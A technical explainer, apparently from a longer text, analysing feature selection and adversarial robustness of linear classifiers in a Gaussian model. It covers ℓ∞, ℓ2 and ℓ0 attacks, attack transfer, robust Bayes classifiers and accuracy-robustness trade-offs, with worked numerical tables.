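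The simulations used 2,000 features, 2, 5 or 10 classes, and 150 random problems at each setting. The region where classification beat chance followed the new boundary better than the old one, even with few classes. The higher criticism cut-off performed close to the best possible cut-off, and it kept many useless features, as it does for two classes.

They then tested the method on five biological data sets, comparing classifiers trained on all the features with the same classifiers trained on the selected ones. The table gives accuracies for logistic regression, averaged over five rounds of cross-validation.

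| Data set | Samples | Features | Classes | All features | Selected features | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse heart gene expression, by time of day | 130 | 46,120 | 8 | 29.9% | 75.2% | 1.0% |
| Worm gene expression, by bacterial diet | 72 | 672 | 4 | 71.5% | 80.3% | 8.9% |
| Human blood metabolites, by diet and study phase | 70 | 736 | 4 | 58.2% | 80.1% | 14.6% |
| Zebrafish liver metabolites, by chemical exposure | 62 | 117 | 4 | 60.8% | 71.3% | 33.7% |
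| Human bile duct small RNA, by tissue type | 36 | 803 | 3 | 83.0% | 98.7% | 8.5% |

The largest gain is on the data set with by far the most features per sample, as noise accumulation would predict. On that data set, a support vector machine, a more flexible classifier, scored 13.6% with all the features, barely above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight classes, and 69.3% with the selected 1%. The smaller gains are less certain. On the zebrafish data, accuracy improved by 10.5 points, but each of the two accuracies has a standard error of about six points.

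The comparison also favours the new method somewhat, because Moryoussef and Kipnis used whichever of two per-feature tests gave the higher accuracy on each data set. The baselines on real data do no feature selection, so the results are good evidence that selection helps when features greatly outnumber samples. They are weak evidence that higher criticism selects better than other rules; the stronger evidence for that is in the theory and the simulations.

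## Why does a tiny change to every feature defeat the classifier?

An adversary who knows a linear classifier's weights can push every feature slightly in the direction that favours the wrong class. Each push has little effect alone, but the effects add up, while the noise in the features largely cancels.

### The worst change to every feature

A linear classifier sign(wᵀx) is right when y·wᵀx, its score for the true label, is positive. A change δ to the input adds y(w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d) to that score. If the adversary may move each feature by at most ε (an ℓ∞ budget), each term can be made as small as −ε|wᵢ|, independently of the others. The worst change is therefore

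δ = −yε·sign(w),

which lowers the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). The sum in brackets is the ℓ1 norm of the weights, ‖w‖₁. The reduction is the same for every input, so the adversary only needs to know the label. The robust accuracy is

Φ((wᵀμ − ε‖w‖₁) / σ‖w‖₂).

In the running example, where the weights are all equal, the formula becomes Φ((η − ε)√d/σ), with η = 0.03.

| Change to each feature | Robust accuracy |
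|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% |
| 0.03 | 50% |
| 0.06 | 0.13% |

A change of 0.03 cancels the signal in every feature and leaves only noise. A change of 0.06 reverses the signal, so the classifier is wrong as often as it used to be right. But 0.06 is 6% of the standard deviation of each feature's noise, which is too small a change to notice by looking at one feature.

The damage from the attack depends on the ratio of ‖w‖₁ to ‖w‖₂. This ratio is 1 when all the weight is on one feature and √k when the weight is spread equally over k features, because k weights of size a have ‖w‖₁ = ka and ‖w‖₂ = √k·a. The following signals all have length 3, so they give the same standard accuracy, 99.87%.

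| Useful features | Mean of each | Accuracy when ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 99.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 86.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.13% |

A classifier learned from data can be far more fragile than this, because it also puts weight on useless features. In the earlier million-feature example, changing each feature by 0.0011 lowers accuracy from 81% to 50% for the classifier that uses every estimated mean. About 96% of the damage comes from changes to the useless features. Keeping only the features whose estimated means are at least three standard errors from zero raises the change needed to about 0.02, which is still less than the 0.03 needed to defeat a classifier that uses the true μ.

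Correlated noise can have a similar effect. In the earlier two-feature example, the feature with no signal helps the classifier subtract noise, but it also gives the adversary a second feature to shift. If the adversary can shift each feature by up to 0.5, the useful feature alone gives 69% accuracy, while the two features together give only 55%.

### Random changes cancel

For class +1, the features' sum averages 300 with a standard deviation of 100. If each feature moves up or down by 0.06 at random, the sum changes by an amount with mean zero and standard deviation √10,000 × 0.06 = 6, and accuracy falls from 99.87% to 99.86%. To cancel the average of 300, downward moves would have to outnumber upward ones by 5,000, which is 50 standard deviations from the expected difference of zero.

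The adversary lowers accuracy to 97.7% by changing each feature by 0.01. To do the same harm, random changes would have to be about 1.1, which is over a hundred times as large and larger than the noise already present. Random changes with no preferred direction can't push this classifier's accuracy below 50%, however large they are.

### Attacks limited in Euclidean length

If the budget limits the length of the whole change (an ℓ2 budget), the worst change points straight along the weights, δ = −yεw/‖w‖₂, and lowers the score by ε‖w‖₂. The robust accuracy of the Bayes classifier is then

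Φ((‖μ‖₂ − ε)/σ).

In the running example, an attack of length 3 reduces accuracy to 50%, and one of length 6 reduces it to 0.13%. These are the same attacks as before, measured by length. Both are much shorter than the noise in a typical input, which has a length of about 100.

Under an ℓ2 budget, vulnerability doesn't depend on whether the signal is spread out or concentrated. A single feature with mean 3 is exactly as vulnerable as 10,000 features with mean 0.03. The attack on the single feature is more visible, though, because it has to move that feature by three standard deviations of its noise. Kumano makes the ℓ2 budget comparable to a limit of ε on the change to each feature by writing it as ε√d, the length of a change of ε to every feature.

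*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proved that a linear classifier tolerates random changes about √d times as long as the worst-case change. A random change in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length along any fixed line, such as the line through the class centres. In the running example, a random change of length about 300 has only a 16% chance of moving an input across the boundary from 3 units away. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the √d result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries are only slightly curved.

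Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the vulnerability with small images that contain a vertical line in one class and a horizontal line in the other. They add a small constant a to every pixel in one class and subtract it from every pixel in the other. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by total brightness, but a change of length a√d defeats it, and a can be arbitrarily small. A quadratic classifier can detect the direction of the line, and fooling it takes a visible change. They conclude that the vulnerability comes from using classifiers that are not flexible enough for the task. That conclusion doesn't apply to the Gaussian model, which has no equivalent of the line. The linear rule is already the most accurate rule possible there, and a more flexible rule would have no stronger feature to use.

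### Attacks on a few features

An ℓ0 budget doesn't limit how far each changed feature moves, so changing one feature is enough to defeat a linear classifier. In the running example, setting a single feature to −1,000 makes the sum negative for almost every input of class +1. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, give the error of a linear rule under such an attack as 50%, but it is 100% under their own definition of robust error, in which the adversary makes the worst change for each input and label.

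The rule can be repaired by truncation. The repaired classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, sorts the products, discards the k largest and the k smallest, and adds the rest. An adversary who changes k features can no longer get an extreme value into the sum, because any product outside the range of the original products is discarded. Changing k features can provably shift the truncated sum by at most 6k times the largest original product. With 10,000 normally distributed features, the largest is only about four standard deviations from zero.

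The adversary's best attack on truncation is to make the k highest features extremely low. The classifier then discards these and the k highest of the remaining features, so it sums the 10,000 − 2k lowest original values. The table gives the resulting accuracy in the running example and includes the earlier majority rule, which gives each feature only one vote.

| Features changed | Plain sum | Truncated sum | Majority of signs |
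|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 99.87% | 99.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| 10 | 0% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 62% | 92% |
| 100 | 0% | 3% | 65% |

Under the majority rule, the number of changes needed to eliminate the correct sign's lead is of order √d. The correct sign leads by about 240 votes on average, and each changed feature reduces the lead by two, so about 120 changes are enough. If the number of features grows while joint accuracy stays at 99.87%, each mean must shrink as 3/√d, and the lead grows only as 2.4√d. With a million features, about 1,200 changes would be enough.

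The exact theorem is in a later paper, Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2022), *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution*. Every feature has mean c/√d for a fixed c (3 in the running example), and the noise is independent with the same known distribution in each feature. That distribution must meet some smoothness conditions, which the normal distribution does. As d grows:

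- If the number of changes stays below d^(1/2−a) for some positive a, the error of the truncated classifier tends to the Bayes error, as if there were no adversary.
- If it stays above d^(1/2+a), the error of every classifier tends to at least one half.

The theorem does not cover budgets that are a constant multiple of √d, where accuracy collapses in the table above. For equal means and normal noise, the 2021 paper narrows the uncovered range to budgets between √(d/log d) and √d·log d, which differ only by logarithmic factors.

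The 2021 paper's proof of the impossibility half for normal noise uses an adversary who makes each feature look the same in both classes. Suppose the feature's mean is positive for class +1 and the true label is +1. The adversary leaves negative values alone. Positive values are too common in this class, so the adversary keeps each one only with probability equal to its density under class −1 divided by its density under class +1, and otherwise replaces it with a random number between −1 and 1. For label −1, the signs are reversed. In the running example, this changes about 2.4% of the features, or 239 on average with a standard deviation of 15. An adversary who may change 300 features can therefore almost always remove all evidence of the label, leaving no classifier able to do better than guessing.

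The guarantee for truncation is much less useful at this size. With 10,000 features, a signal vector of length 1 and a single changed feature, the 2021 bound allows an error of 61%, which is worse than guessing. The accuracies above therefore come from direct calculation.

The sharp threshold also depends on the signal being spread evenly. If one mean is d^(−1/3) and the rest are of order d^(−1/2), the 2021 analysis guarantees safety only up to about d^(1/3) changes when the classifier uses every feature, but up to about d^(1/2) when it ignores the strongest one. If the features instead have many different levels of strength, there may be no threshold. In one example, d^(1/4) changes raise the lowest possible error from 16% to 24% in the limit of large d, and the error keeps rising gradually as more changes are allowed. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) combines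 truncation with adversarial training, which fits a model to altered examples, and proves that the combination is near-optimal in the Gaussian model.

### The linear explanation of adversarial examples

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that tiny changes fool neural networks because the networks behave nearly linearly. Researchers had first suspected that the networks were too nonlinear or had overfitted their training data. Changing each of d features by ε can shift a linear score by ε times d times the average size of a weight, so the shift grows with the number of features even though no feature moves by more than ε. Neural networks are built from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train, so they should have the same weakness.

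This led to the fast gradient sign method. It computes how a small change in each feature would affect the network's training loss, then moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear classifier, this is exactly the worst ℓ∞ attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Changing each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error to 99%. Changes of the same size caused an 89.4% error rate in a maxout network, a type of neural network, trained on all ten digits. Training that network on images with random noise barely helped. Its error under attack was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, as one would expect if random changes cancel.

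The shift in the score grows in proportion to d, but so does the signal. In the Gaussian model with equal means, the breaking point is ε = η for any number of features, and when ε is smaller than η, adding features makes the classifier more robust. With ε = 0.02, going from 10,000 to 40,000 features of mean 0.03 raises robust accuracy from 84% to 97.7%. The attack exploits the weakness of the individual features. High dimension doesn't cause the vulnerability on its own, but it lets a classifier be accurate even when every feature is weak.

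Researchers dispute how well this explanation fits neural networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's assumption that a network is linear around each input. Many networks are made of linear pieces, and the straight path from an original image to its attacked version crossed many of them. Paths in the directions chosen by the fast gradient sign method crossed more pieces than paths in random directions. This rules out exact linearity, but a function with many pieces can still be close to linear overall, so the number of pieces doesn't show how much the nonlinearity matters.

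Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, raise another objection. Attacks that take many small steps, recomputing the direction each time, work better on networks than a single step does. On a truly linear classifier, the first direction is already the best, so recomputing it gains nothing. They also cite Tanay and Griffin, who argued in 2016 that the boundary between classes tilts so that it passes close to the data, and they report that researchers have no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

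The role of dimension has better support. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) attacked networks on the same images at several resolutions and found that the distortion needed for a given success rate fell as resolution rose. The Gaussian model would predict this if extra pixels act as extra weak features, since at constant accuracy the breaking point shrinks like 1/√d. But other mechanisms would produce the same trend, and the paper leaves open whether the trend comes from the geometry and the data or from the design of the networks.

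### Why one attack works on many classifiers

An attack built for one classifier often fools another that was trained separately. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that models trained on different samples learn similar weights because learning works, and so are vulnerable in the same direction. In the Gaussian model, we can calculate how well such an attack transfers. Suppose two people draw separate samples from the running example and each weight the features by their estimated means. An adversary then attacks one classifier by moving each feature by 0.06, using the signs of the other classifier's weights to choose the direction.

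| Training examples for each classifier | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Attacked through the other classifier | Attacked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81% | 68% | below 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 26% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

An attack transfers better between classifiers when they are trained on more examples. With 100 examples, estimation errors specific to each training sample dominate the weights, so a direct attack on one classifier is very effective against it but largely useless against a classifier trained on a different sample. With 10,000 examples, both classifiers' weights are close to μ, so the same attack works on both.

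An adversary who knows μ doesn't need a classifier to copy. Subtracting 2μ from every input of class +1, and adding it to every input of class −1, gives each class exactly the distribution of the other. Any classifier with standard accuracy A then has accuracy 1 − A, whether it is linear or not and however it was trained. In the running example this is the change of 0.06 to each feature. (Whether such an input still belongs to its original class is a separate question, taken up later.)

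Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved a more general result that doesn't require Gaussian data. If two linear classifiers are trained on independent samples from one distribution, and each is confidently right on most of its sample, then with high probability a single direction fools both on most of the training inputs. The theorem doesn't limit how far an input must move in that direction, so it doesn't show that a small change is enough. It also assumes inputs of bounded length, and for inputs about 100 units long, as in the running example, it guarantees nothing without tens of thousands of examples. The paper also illustrates a case where two accurate linear classifiers have boundaries at such different angles that the most natural attack on either doesn't affect the other.

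Attacks on neural networks also transfer partially to other models. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a maxout network and gave the altered digits to two simpler models. When the maxout network and a linear model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which is strongly nonlinear, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that linear behaviour accounts for a significant part of transfer but not all of it. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) links transfer to whether a model's internal features preserve the direction between the class means, and constructs a task on which attacks do not transfer between linear and quadratic models.

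*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer between networks that detect faked images depends heavily on what the networks share, including their architecture, pretraining and training data. It cautions that an attack may fail to transfer because the two networks differ, rather than because the target is robust. The classifiers trained on 100 examples illustrate this, since they keep 68% accuracy against an attack built against another classifier but almost none against attacks built against them.

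## What is the best possible classifier against an adversary?

When a classifier fails under attack, a different rule might do better. To find out, we can compare it with the robust Bayes classifier, which has the highest robust accuracy that any rule could reach with exact knowledge of the distribution. In the two-class Gaussian model with equally common classes, the robust Bayes classifier is linear under either an ℓ2 or an ℓ∞ budget. With independent noise, its weights can be computed from μ and ε with simple arithmetic.

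### Why the best answer at one point depends on its neighbours

For standard accuracy, the Bayes classifier picks the more probable class at each input separately, because the label at one point has no effect on whether the label at another is right. Under attack, an input counts as correct only if every point within the budget receives the right label, so the label at one point affects whether the inputs around it count as correct.

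*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with three Gaussian classes on a line. Their centres are at −μ, 0 and μ, and they make up 35%, 30% and 35% of the inputs. Suppose that μ is 2, the noise has standard deviation 1 and the adversary's budget is 0.5. At x = 0, the middle class is more than three times as likely as the other two together, so the Bayes classifier answers "middle" there, as it does everywhere between about −0.92 and 0.92. It misclassifies 20.5% of unaltered inputs and 39.9% of attacked ones. A rule that uses only the sign of x never answers "middle", even at x = 0, where its answer is unlikely to be right. This rule misclassifies more unaltered inputs than the Bayes classifier (31.6%) but fewer attacked ones (34.7%), so it is the more robust of the two.

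The middle region does badly under attack because it has a border on each side, and inputs within 0.5 of either border are unsafe, so a region narrower than 1 would protect nothing. Dobriban and colleagues found that the best rule's middle region can therefore appear or vanish abruptly. In this example, if the outer classes stay equally common, the best rule has no middle region until the middle class makes up about 38% of the inputs, and then the region appears with a width of about 2.4. These results apply only to rules that cut the line into one interval per class. Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that no other rule does better, but they prove it only in special cases.

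### A limit on every classifier

This question has a complete answer for two classes. Suppose an input of class +1 and an input of class −1 are close enough for the adversary to move both to the same point. A classifier gives that point a single label, so it misclassifies at least one of them.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives an exact limit on robust accuracy. It pairs off inputs from the two classes to form as many pairs as possible in which the adversary can make both inputs identical. Every classifier gets at least one input in each pair wrong. If there are 100 inputs in each class and 40 such pairs, every classifier makes at least 40 errors on the 200 inputs, so robust accuracy can't exceed 80%.

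Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, extends this count to continuous distributions. Matching two inputs has cost 0 if the adversary can make them coincide, and 1 otherwise. The lowest total cost C is the smallest possible share of inputs left unmatched, and the lowest possible robust error is (1 − C)/2. In the example with 40 pairs, C is 0.6 and the error is 20%. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, some classifier always reaches this limit.

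In the Gaussian model, the adversary can create such pairs by sliding the two classes towards each other. Choose a shift z within the budget, subtract it from every input of class +1, and add it to every input of class −1. The classes are now centred at μ − z and −(μ − z), and they overlap more than before. Every classifier now faces an ordinary problem with these new centres, so with independent noise its accuracy is at most Φ(‖μ − z‖₂/σ). The adversary does best by choosing the z that leaves the shortest remainder. If we write m for that remainder, no classifier of any kind has robust accuracy above

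Φ(‖m‖₂/σ).

### Why a linear rule reaches the limit

The rule sign(mᵀx) has exactly this robust accuracy. The shift z is the permitted change closest to μ. The permitted changes form a convex set, so the straight line from z to any other permitted change stays inside the set. If some permitted change reached further than z in the direction of m, moving slightly from z towards it would give a permitted change closer to μ, which is impossible. The worst attack on this rule is therefore the same shift z. It leaves a signal of mᵀ(μ − z) = ‖m‖₂² in the score, with noise of standard deviation σ‖m‖₂, so the signal-to-noise ratio is ‖m‖₂/σ.

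The lowest error the classifier can guarantee therefore equals the highest error the adversary can force, and neither side can gain by changing its choice. Bhagoji and colleagues prove this for every Gaussian covariance and every convex budget that permits the opposite of each change it permits. For a general covariance Σ, the adversary minimises √(mᵀΣ⁻¹m) instead of the length of m, and the best weights are Σ⁻¹m. Even a deep network with unlimited data could not beat the linear rule on this problem. The theorem doesn't cover ℓ0 budgets because they aren't convex, which is why the truncated sum, a nonlinear rule, could beat every linear rule under them.

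The pairing limit also applies to data that isn't Gaussian. Bhagoji and colleagues computed it for 2,000 training images from each of two classes in three standard image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Under ℓ2 budgets, adversarially trained networks made more errors than the minimum set by the limit, and the gap widened as the budget grew. Training no longer converged at budgets above 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. Under ℓ∞ budgets, the limit was zero at almost every budget because the images are far apart.

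However, a limit computed from a sample can greatly overstate the accuracy possible on new inputs. In the running example (10,000 features with mean 0.03 and noise 1), two inputs of opposite classes typically lie about 141 units apart. Even among the four million pairs in a sample of 2,000 per class, hardly any would be closer than 135. An adversary with an ℓ2 budget of 60 therefore could not make any pair coincide, and the calculation would allow a classifier with no errors on the sample. But a budget of 3 is enough for the adversary to make the two distributions identical, so no classifier could do better than guessing on new inputs.

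### Shortening the signal or thresholding it

With independent noise, finding the robust Bayes classifier means finding the permitted change closest to μ.

Under an ℓ2 budget, the permitted changes form a ball of radius ε, and the closest one to μ lies on the straight line from the origin to μ. The remainder is

m = (1 − ε/‖μ‖₂)·μ.

The adversary shortens the signal vector by ε without changing its direction. The best weights are therefore still proportional to μ, and the ordinary Bayes classifier is also optimal against the adversary, with robust accuracy Φ((‖μ‖₂ − ε)/σ). If ε is at least ‖μ‖₂, the adversary can remove the signal entirely.

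Under an ℓ∞ budget, the adversary can choose each coordinate of z separately. It removes up to ε from each mean, and stops at zero if the mean is smaller than that. The remainder is

mᵢ = sign(μᵢ)·max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0).

This is soft thresholding by the amount ε. Any mean of size ε or less becomes zero, so the robust Bayes classifier gives that feature no weight. Earlier, thresholding removed features too weak to detect in the training data, and more data lowered the cut-off. Here the cut-off is ε regardless of the amount of data.

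Noise does not affect which features the best classifier uses against an adversary. If each feature i has independent noise with its own level σᵢ, the best weight is mᵢ/σᵢ², so a less noisy feature gets more weight, but only if its mean exceeds ε. A feature with mean 0.03 and noise 0.001 would classify almost perfectly on its own without an adversary, but an adversary with a budget of 0.03 can shift its mean to zero.

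### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

Suppose one feature has mean 2 and 10,000 others have mean 0.03, all with noise of standard deviation 1. The squared length of μ is 4 + 9 = 13, so the ordinary Bayes classifier has an accuracy of Φ(√13), or 99.98%. The weak features contribute more than two thirds of its squared signal-to-noise ratio.

Suppose the adversary changes each feature by 0.06. The ordinary classifier weights each feature by its mean, so the attack lowers its average score by 0.06 × (2 + 300) = 18.12, from 13 to −5.12. Robust accuracy is then Φ(−5.12/√13), or about 8%. The weak features account for 18 of the 18.12 lost.

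The robust Bayes classifier ignores the weak features and uses only the strong one. Its standard accuracy is Φ(2), or 97.7%, and its robust accuracy is Φ(1.94), or 97.4%. When the adversary's budget is smaller, the best classifier is a compromise between this rule and the standard Bayes classifier.

| Budget | Ordinary optimum, attacked | Robust optimum, attacked | Robust optimum, unaltered inputs |
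|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.98% | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| 0.01 | 99.72% | 99.76% | 99.98% |
| 0.02 | 97.3% | 98.7% | 99.91% |
| 0.03 | 86.3% | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| 0.06 | 7.8% | 97.4% | 97.7% |

At a budget of 0.01, the two rules hardly differ. At 0.02, soft thresholding cuts the weight of each weak feature by two thirds and that of the strong feature by only 1%. From 0.03 upwards, the weak features have zero weight, and increasing the budget further lowers accuracy under attack very little because the strong feature has a mean of 2.

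In this model, a more robust rule makes many more errors on unaltered inputs. The ordinary rule misclassifies about one in 6,400, while the rule that is best at a budget of 0.06 misclassifies one in 44. Tsipras and colleagues proved a theorem about the conflict between accuracy and robustness in a similar model, with one strong feature and many weak ones.

### Fragile models with nothing to trade

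Without the strong feature, accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. When all the means equal 0.03, soft thresholding subtracts the same amount from each and leaves the direction of the weights unchanged. For any budget below 0.03, adding up the features is therefore the best rule both with and without an adversary. Its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.02 is only 84.1%, but no other rule does better, so sacrificing accuracy would not improve robustness. Above 0.03, the only way to improve on the sum's robust accuracy is to ignore the input, which gives 50% accuracy with or without an attack.

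Having many weak features is therefore enough to explain why an accurate classifier is fragile, but not why a more robust one should be less accurate. If the noise is independent and equally large in every feature, the classes are equally common, and the adversary is ℓ∞, a trade-off between accuracy and robustness among useful classifiers also requires useful features of unequal strength.

The same unequal features produce no trade-off against an ℓ2 adversary, because shortening μ preserves the proportions between them. For instance, in the model with one strong feature, an ℓ2 attack of length 1 lowers the ordinary rule's accuracy from 99.98% to 99.5%, which is the best any rule can achieve under this attack.

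Bhagoji and colleagues trace the difference to the two ways of measuring a change. The noise determines how reliable each direction is, and the budget determines how far the adversary can move an input in that direction. If the permitted changes form an ellipsoid with the same shape as the noise, the same rule is optimal however large the budget is. Independent noise of equal size spreads equally in all directions, so it matches an ℓ2 ball but not the cube of changes that an ℓ∞ budget permits. When the features' means are all the same size, the mean vector points at a corner of the cube, and the mismatch happens to leave the best weights unchanged.

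### When one class is more common

Unequal class sizes produce a trade-off even when the two shapes match. If a fraction π of the inputs belongs to class +1, the ordinary Bayes classifier adds a correction in favour of the more common class. With σ = 1, Dobriban and colleagues prove that the best rule against an ℓ2 adversary with a budget below ‖μ‖₂ is

sign((1 − ε/‖μ‖₂)·μᵀx − q/2), where q = log((1 − π)/π).

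The attack shortens the signal but does not change the correction q/2, so the correction matters more. The weights keep their direction, but the cut-off moves towards the rarer class, which shrinks the region assigned to that class.

One of their examples has ‖μ‖₂ = 1, a budget of 0.5, and 20% of the inputs in class +1. The formulas give these errors.

| Rule | Error on unaltered inputs | Error under attack |
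|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Robust optimum | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Always answer −1 | 20% | 20% |

Under attack, the classifier that is optimal without an adversary does worse than a rule that ignores the input. The classifier that is optimal against the adversary does slightly better than both by protecting the common class, but it misclassifies about 81% of the rare class under attack.

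The transport theorem for Gaussian classes covers only equally common classes, so Dobriban and colleagues needed another proof. They used a property of the normal distribution called Gaussian isoperimetry. Of all regions with a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when it expands by a distance ε. An attack expands the region of wrong answers by this distance, so a flat boundary adds the least error. For any classifier, some rule of the form sign(μᵀx − c) is at least as good both on unaltered inputs and under attack. Varying the cut-off c therefore gives every best trade-off between error on unaltered inputs and error under attack.

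They also prove a partial converse in one dimension. If a rule's decision regions meet certain width conditions and its robust error is close to the ordinary Bayes error, the rule must be close to a single cut-off, so a more elaborate boundary brings no benefit in that case.

For ℓ∞ attacks on classes of unequal size, they show that soft thresholding gives the best weights among linear classifiers, with the same correction q/2. They extend the result to all classifiers when only one mean is nonzero, because the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms agree on a single feature. When several means are nonzero and the classes are unequal, neither their theorem nor the transport theorem rules out a better nonlinear classifier.

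### Correlated or uneven noise

With a general covariance Σ, even an ℓ2 adversary can change the best direction. Let w be the weights of the robust Bayes classifier. From the general result, w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z), where z is the adversary's shift. The worst ℓ2 attack points along the weights, so z = τw for some number τ ≥ 0. Substituting this into the first equation gives Σw + τw = μ, and therefore

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ.

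The attack uses its whole budget, which fixes τ through the equation

τ·‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = ε.

Kumano states this solution for budgets smaller than the length of μ, writing the budget as ε√d. The left-hand side rises from zero towards ‖μ‖₂ as τ grows, so each such budget has exactly one τ. The robust accuracy is Φ(√(wᵀΣw)).

In this formula, the robust classifier uses the weights that would be best if every direction had extra noise of variance τ. The extra noise hardly affects directions that are already noisy, but it removes much of the weight from directions with very little noise, which the ordinary rule relies on most. As the budget approaches ‖μ‖₂, the extra noise dominates and the weights turn towards μ.

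Suppose there are two independent features, one with mean 2 and noise 1, and a quieter one with mean 0.3 and noise 0.1. The quiet feature is better on its own, since its mean is three times its noise, while the other's is twice. The ordinary rule gives the quiet feature 15 times the weight of the noisy one and reaches 99.98% accuracy. An attack of length 0.6, twice the quiet feature's mean, lowers this rule's accuracy to 8%. For attacks of this length, τ is about 0.355, and the robust rule gives the quiet feature about 0.56 times the weight of the noisy one. The robust rule has 98.5% standard accuracy and 93.0% robust accuracy.

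The accuracies resemble those in the earlier example with one strong feature, but the quiet feature keeps some weight. Unlike an ℓ∞ adversary, which can attack every feature at full strength at once, an ℓ2 adversary has to divide its budget between the features, so the best classifier never drops a feature completely.

An ℓ2 adversary introduces a trade-off only when μ has components in directions with different noise levels. The same two features show that this can happen without correlation. If all of μ lies in directions with the same noise variance, adding τ to that variance only rescales the weights, and the ordinary rule stays optimal. This is true of the running example with a common correlation of 0.01, because the shared disturbance lies exactly along μ.

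Under an ℓ∞ budget with correlated noise, there is usually no formula as simple as soft thresholding, so we have to solve for the adversary's shift numerically, although small cases can be done by hand. In the earlier example of a useful feature and a correlated helper feature with no signal, the useful feature alone gave 69% accuracy against changes of 0.5. Solving for the shift shows that no classifier can do better, so the helper feature should get no weight.

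### Vulnerability as a mismatch of two geometries

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. In their Gaussian analysis, a learner fits a mean and a covariance to the data, then classifies with weights Σ⁻¹μ.

The fitted covariance defines the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change in an input relative to the noise in that direction. A step in a direction with little noise can be large in Mahalanobis distance but small in ℓ2 distance, which is the distance that limits the adversary. Ilyas and colleagues argue that vulnerability arises from this mismatch. They penalize the adversary for the size of its changes and calculate how far it can raise the learner's loss. For a given total amount of noise, the increase in loss is smallest when the noise is equal in all directions,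 which makes the two distances proportional.

They then ask what a learner would fit if it minimised its loss on attacked inputs. For small budgets, it still learns the true mean, but the covariance becomes

½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4),

where λ is a number that falls as the budget grows. When 1/λ is small compared with the noise variances, this is approximately Σ + (2/λ)I. Robust training therefore adds nearly the same amount of noise variance in every direction, as the exact solution (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ also does. In both cases, the learner comes to treat quiet directions as less reliable than they are on unaltered data.

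Ilyas and colleagues use this to explain why the gradients of robust classifiers look more meaningful to people. The gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector, and in a worst-case comparison over possible means, robust fitting aligns it more closely with the line between the two class centres. In the example with a quiet feature, the ordinary weights make an angle of 78 degrees with μ, and the robust weights make an angle of 21 degrees.

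The two analyses optimise different things, though. Ilyas and colleagues measure the loss by how improbable the attacked inputs are under the fitted model, not by how often the classifier is wrong. Their measure of vulnerability depends on the noise but not on μ, so it is the same whether the class centres are 6 units apart or 600, while robust accuracy at a given budget would be very different.

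The mismatch also accounts for only part of the fragility. In the running example with an ℓ2 adversary, the two geometries match perfectly, yet no classifier does better than chance against an attack of length 3. A mismatch can make an ordinary classifier more fragile than it has to be, but the remaining fragility comes from the distance between the classes, and only better features could reduce it.

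### Resisting most changes instead of all of them

All these limits apply to classifiers that must withstand every change within the budget. Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024) devotes a chapter to probabilistically robust learning, which is meant to balance average and worst-case performance. One way to formalise this is to count an input as correct if the classifier gives the right label after all but a small fraction ρ of the permitted changes.

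For linear rules in the Gaussian model, we can work out what this relaxation gains. Draw the changes uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. In high dimension, the effect of such a change along any fixed direction is approximately normal with standard deviation ε/√d. The classifier then needs a safety margin of only about tε/√d, where t is the value that a standard normal draw exceeds with probability ρ. The best linear rule still has weights proportional to μ, and its accuracy by this standard is approximately

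Φ((‖μ‖₂ − tε/√d)/σ).

In the running example, with a budget of 3, accuracy depends on the tolerated fraction as follows.

| Fraction of changes that may succeed | Safety margin needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 99.83% |
| 1 in a million | 0.14 | 99.79% |
| None | 3 | 50% |

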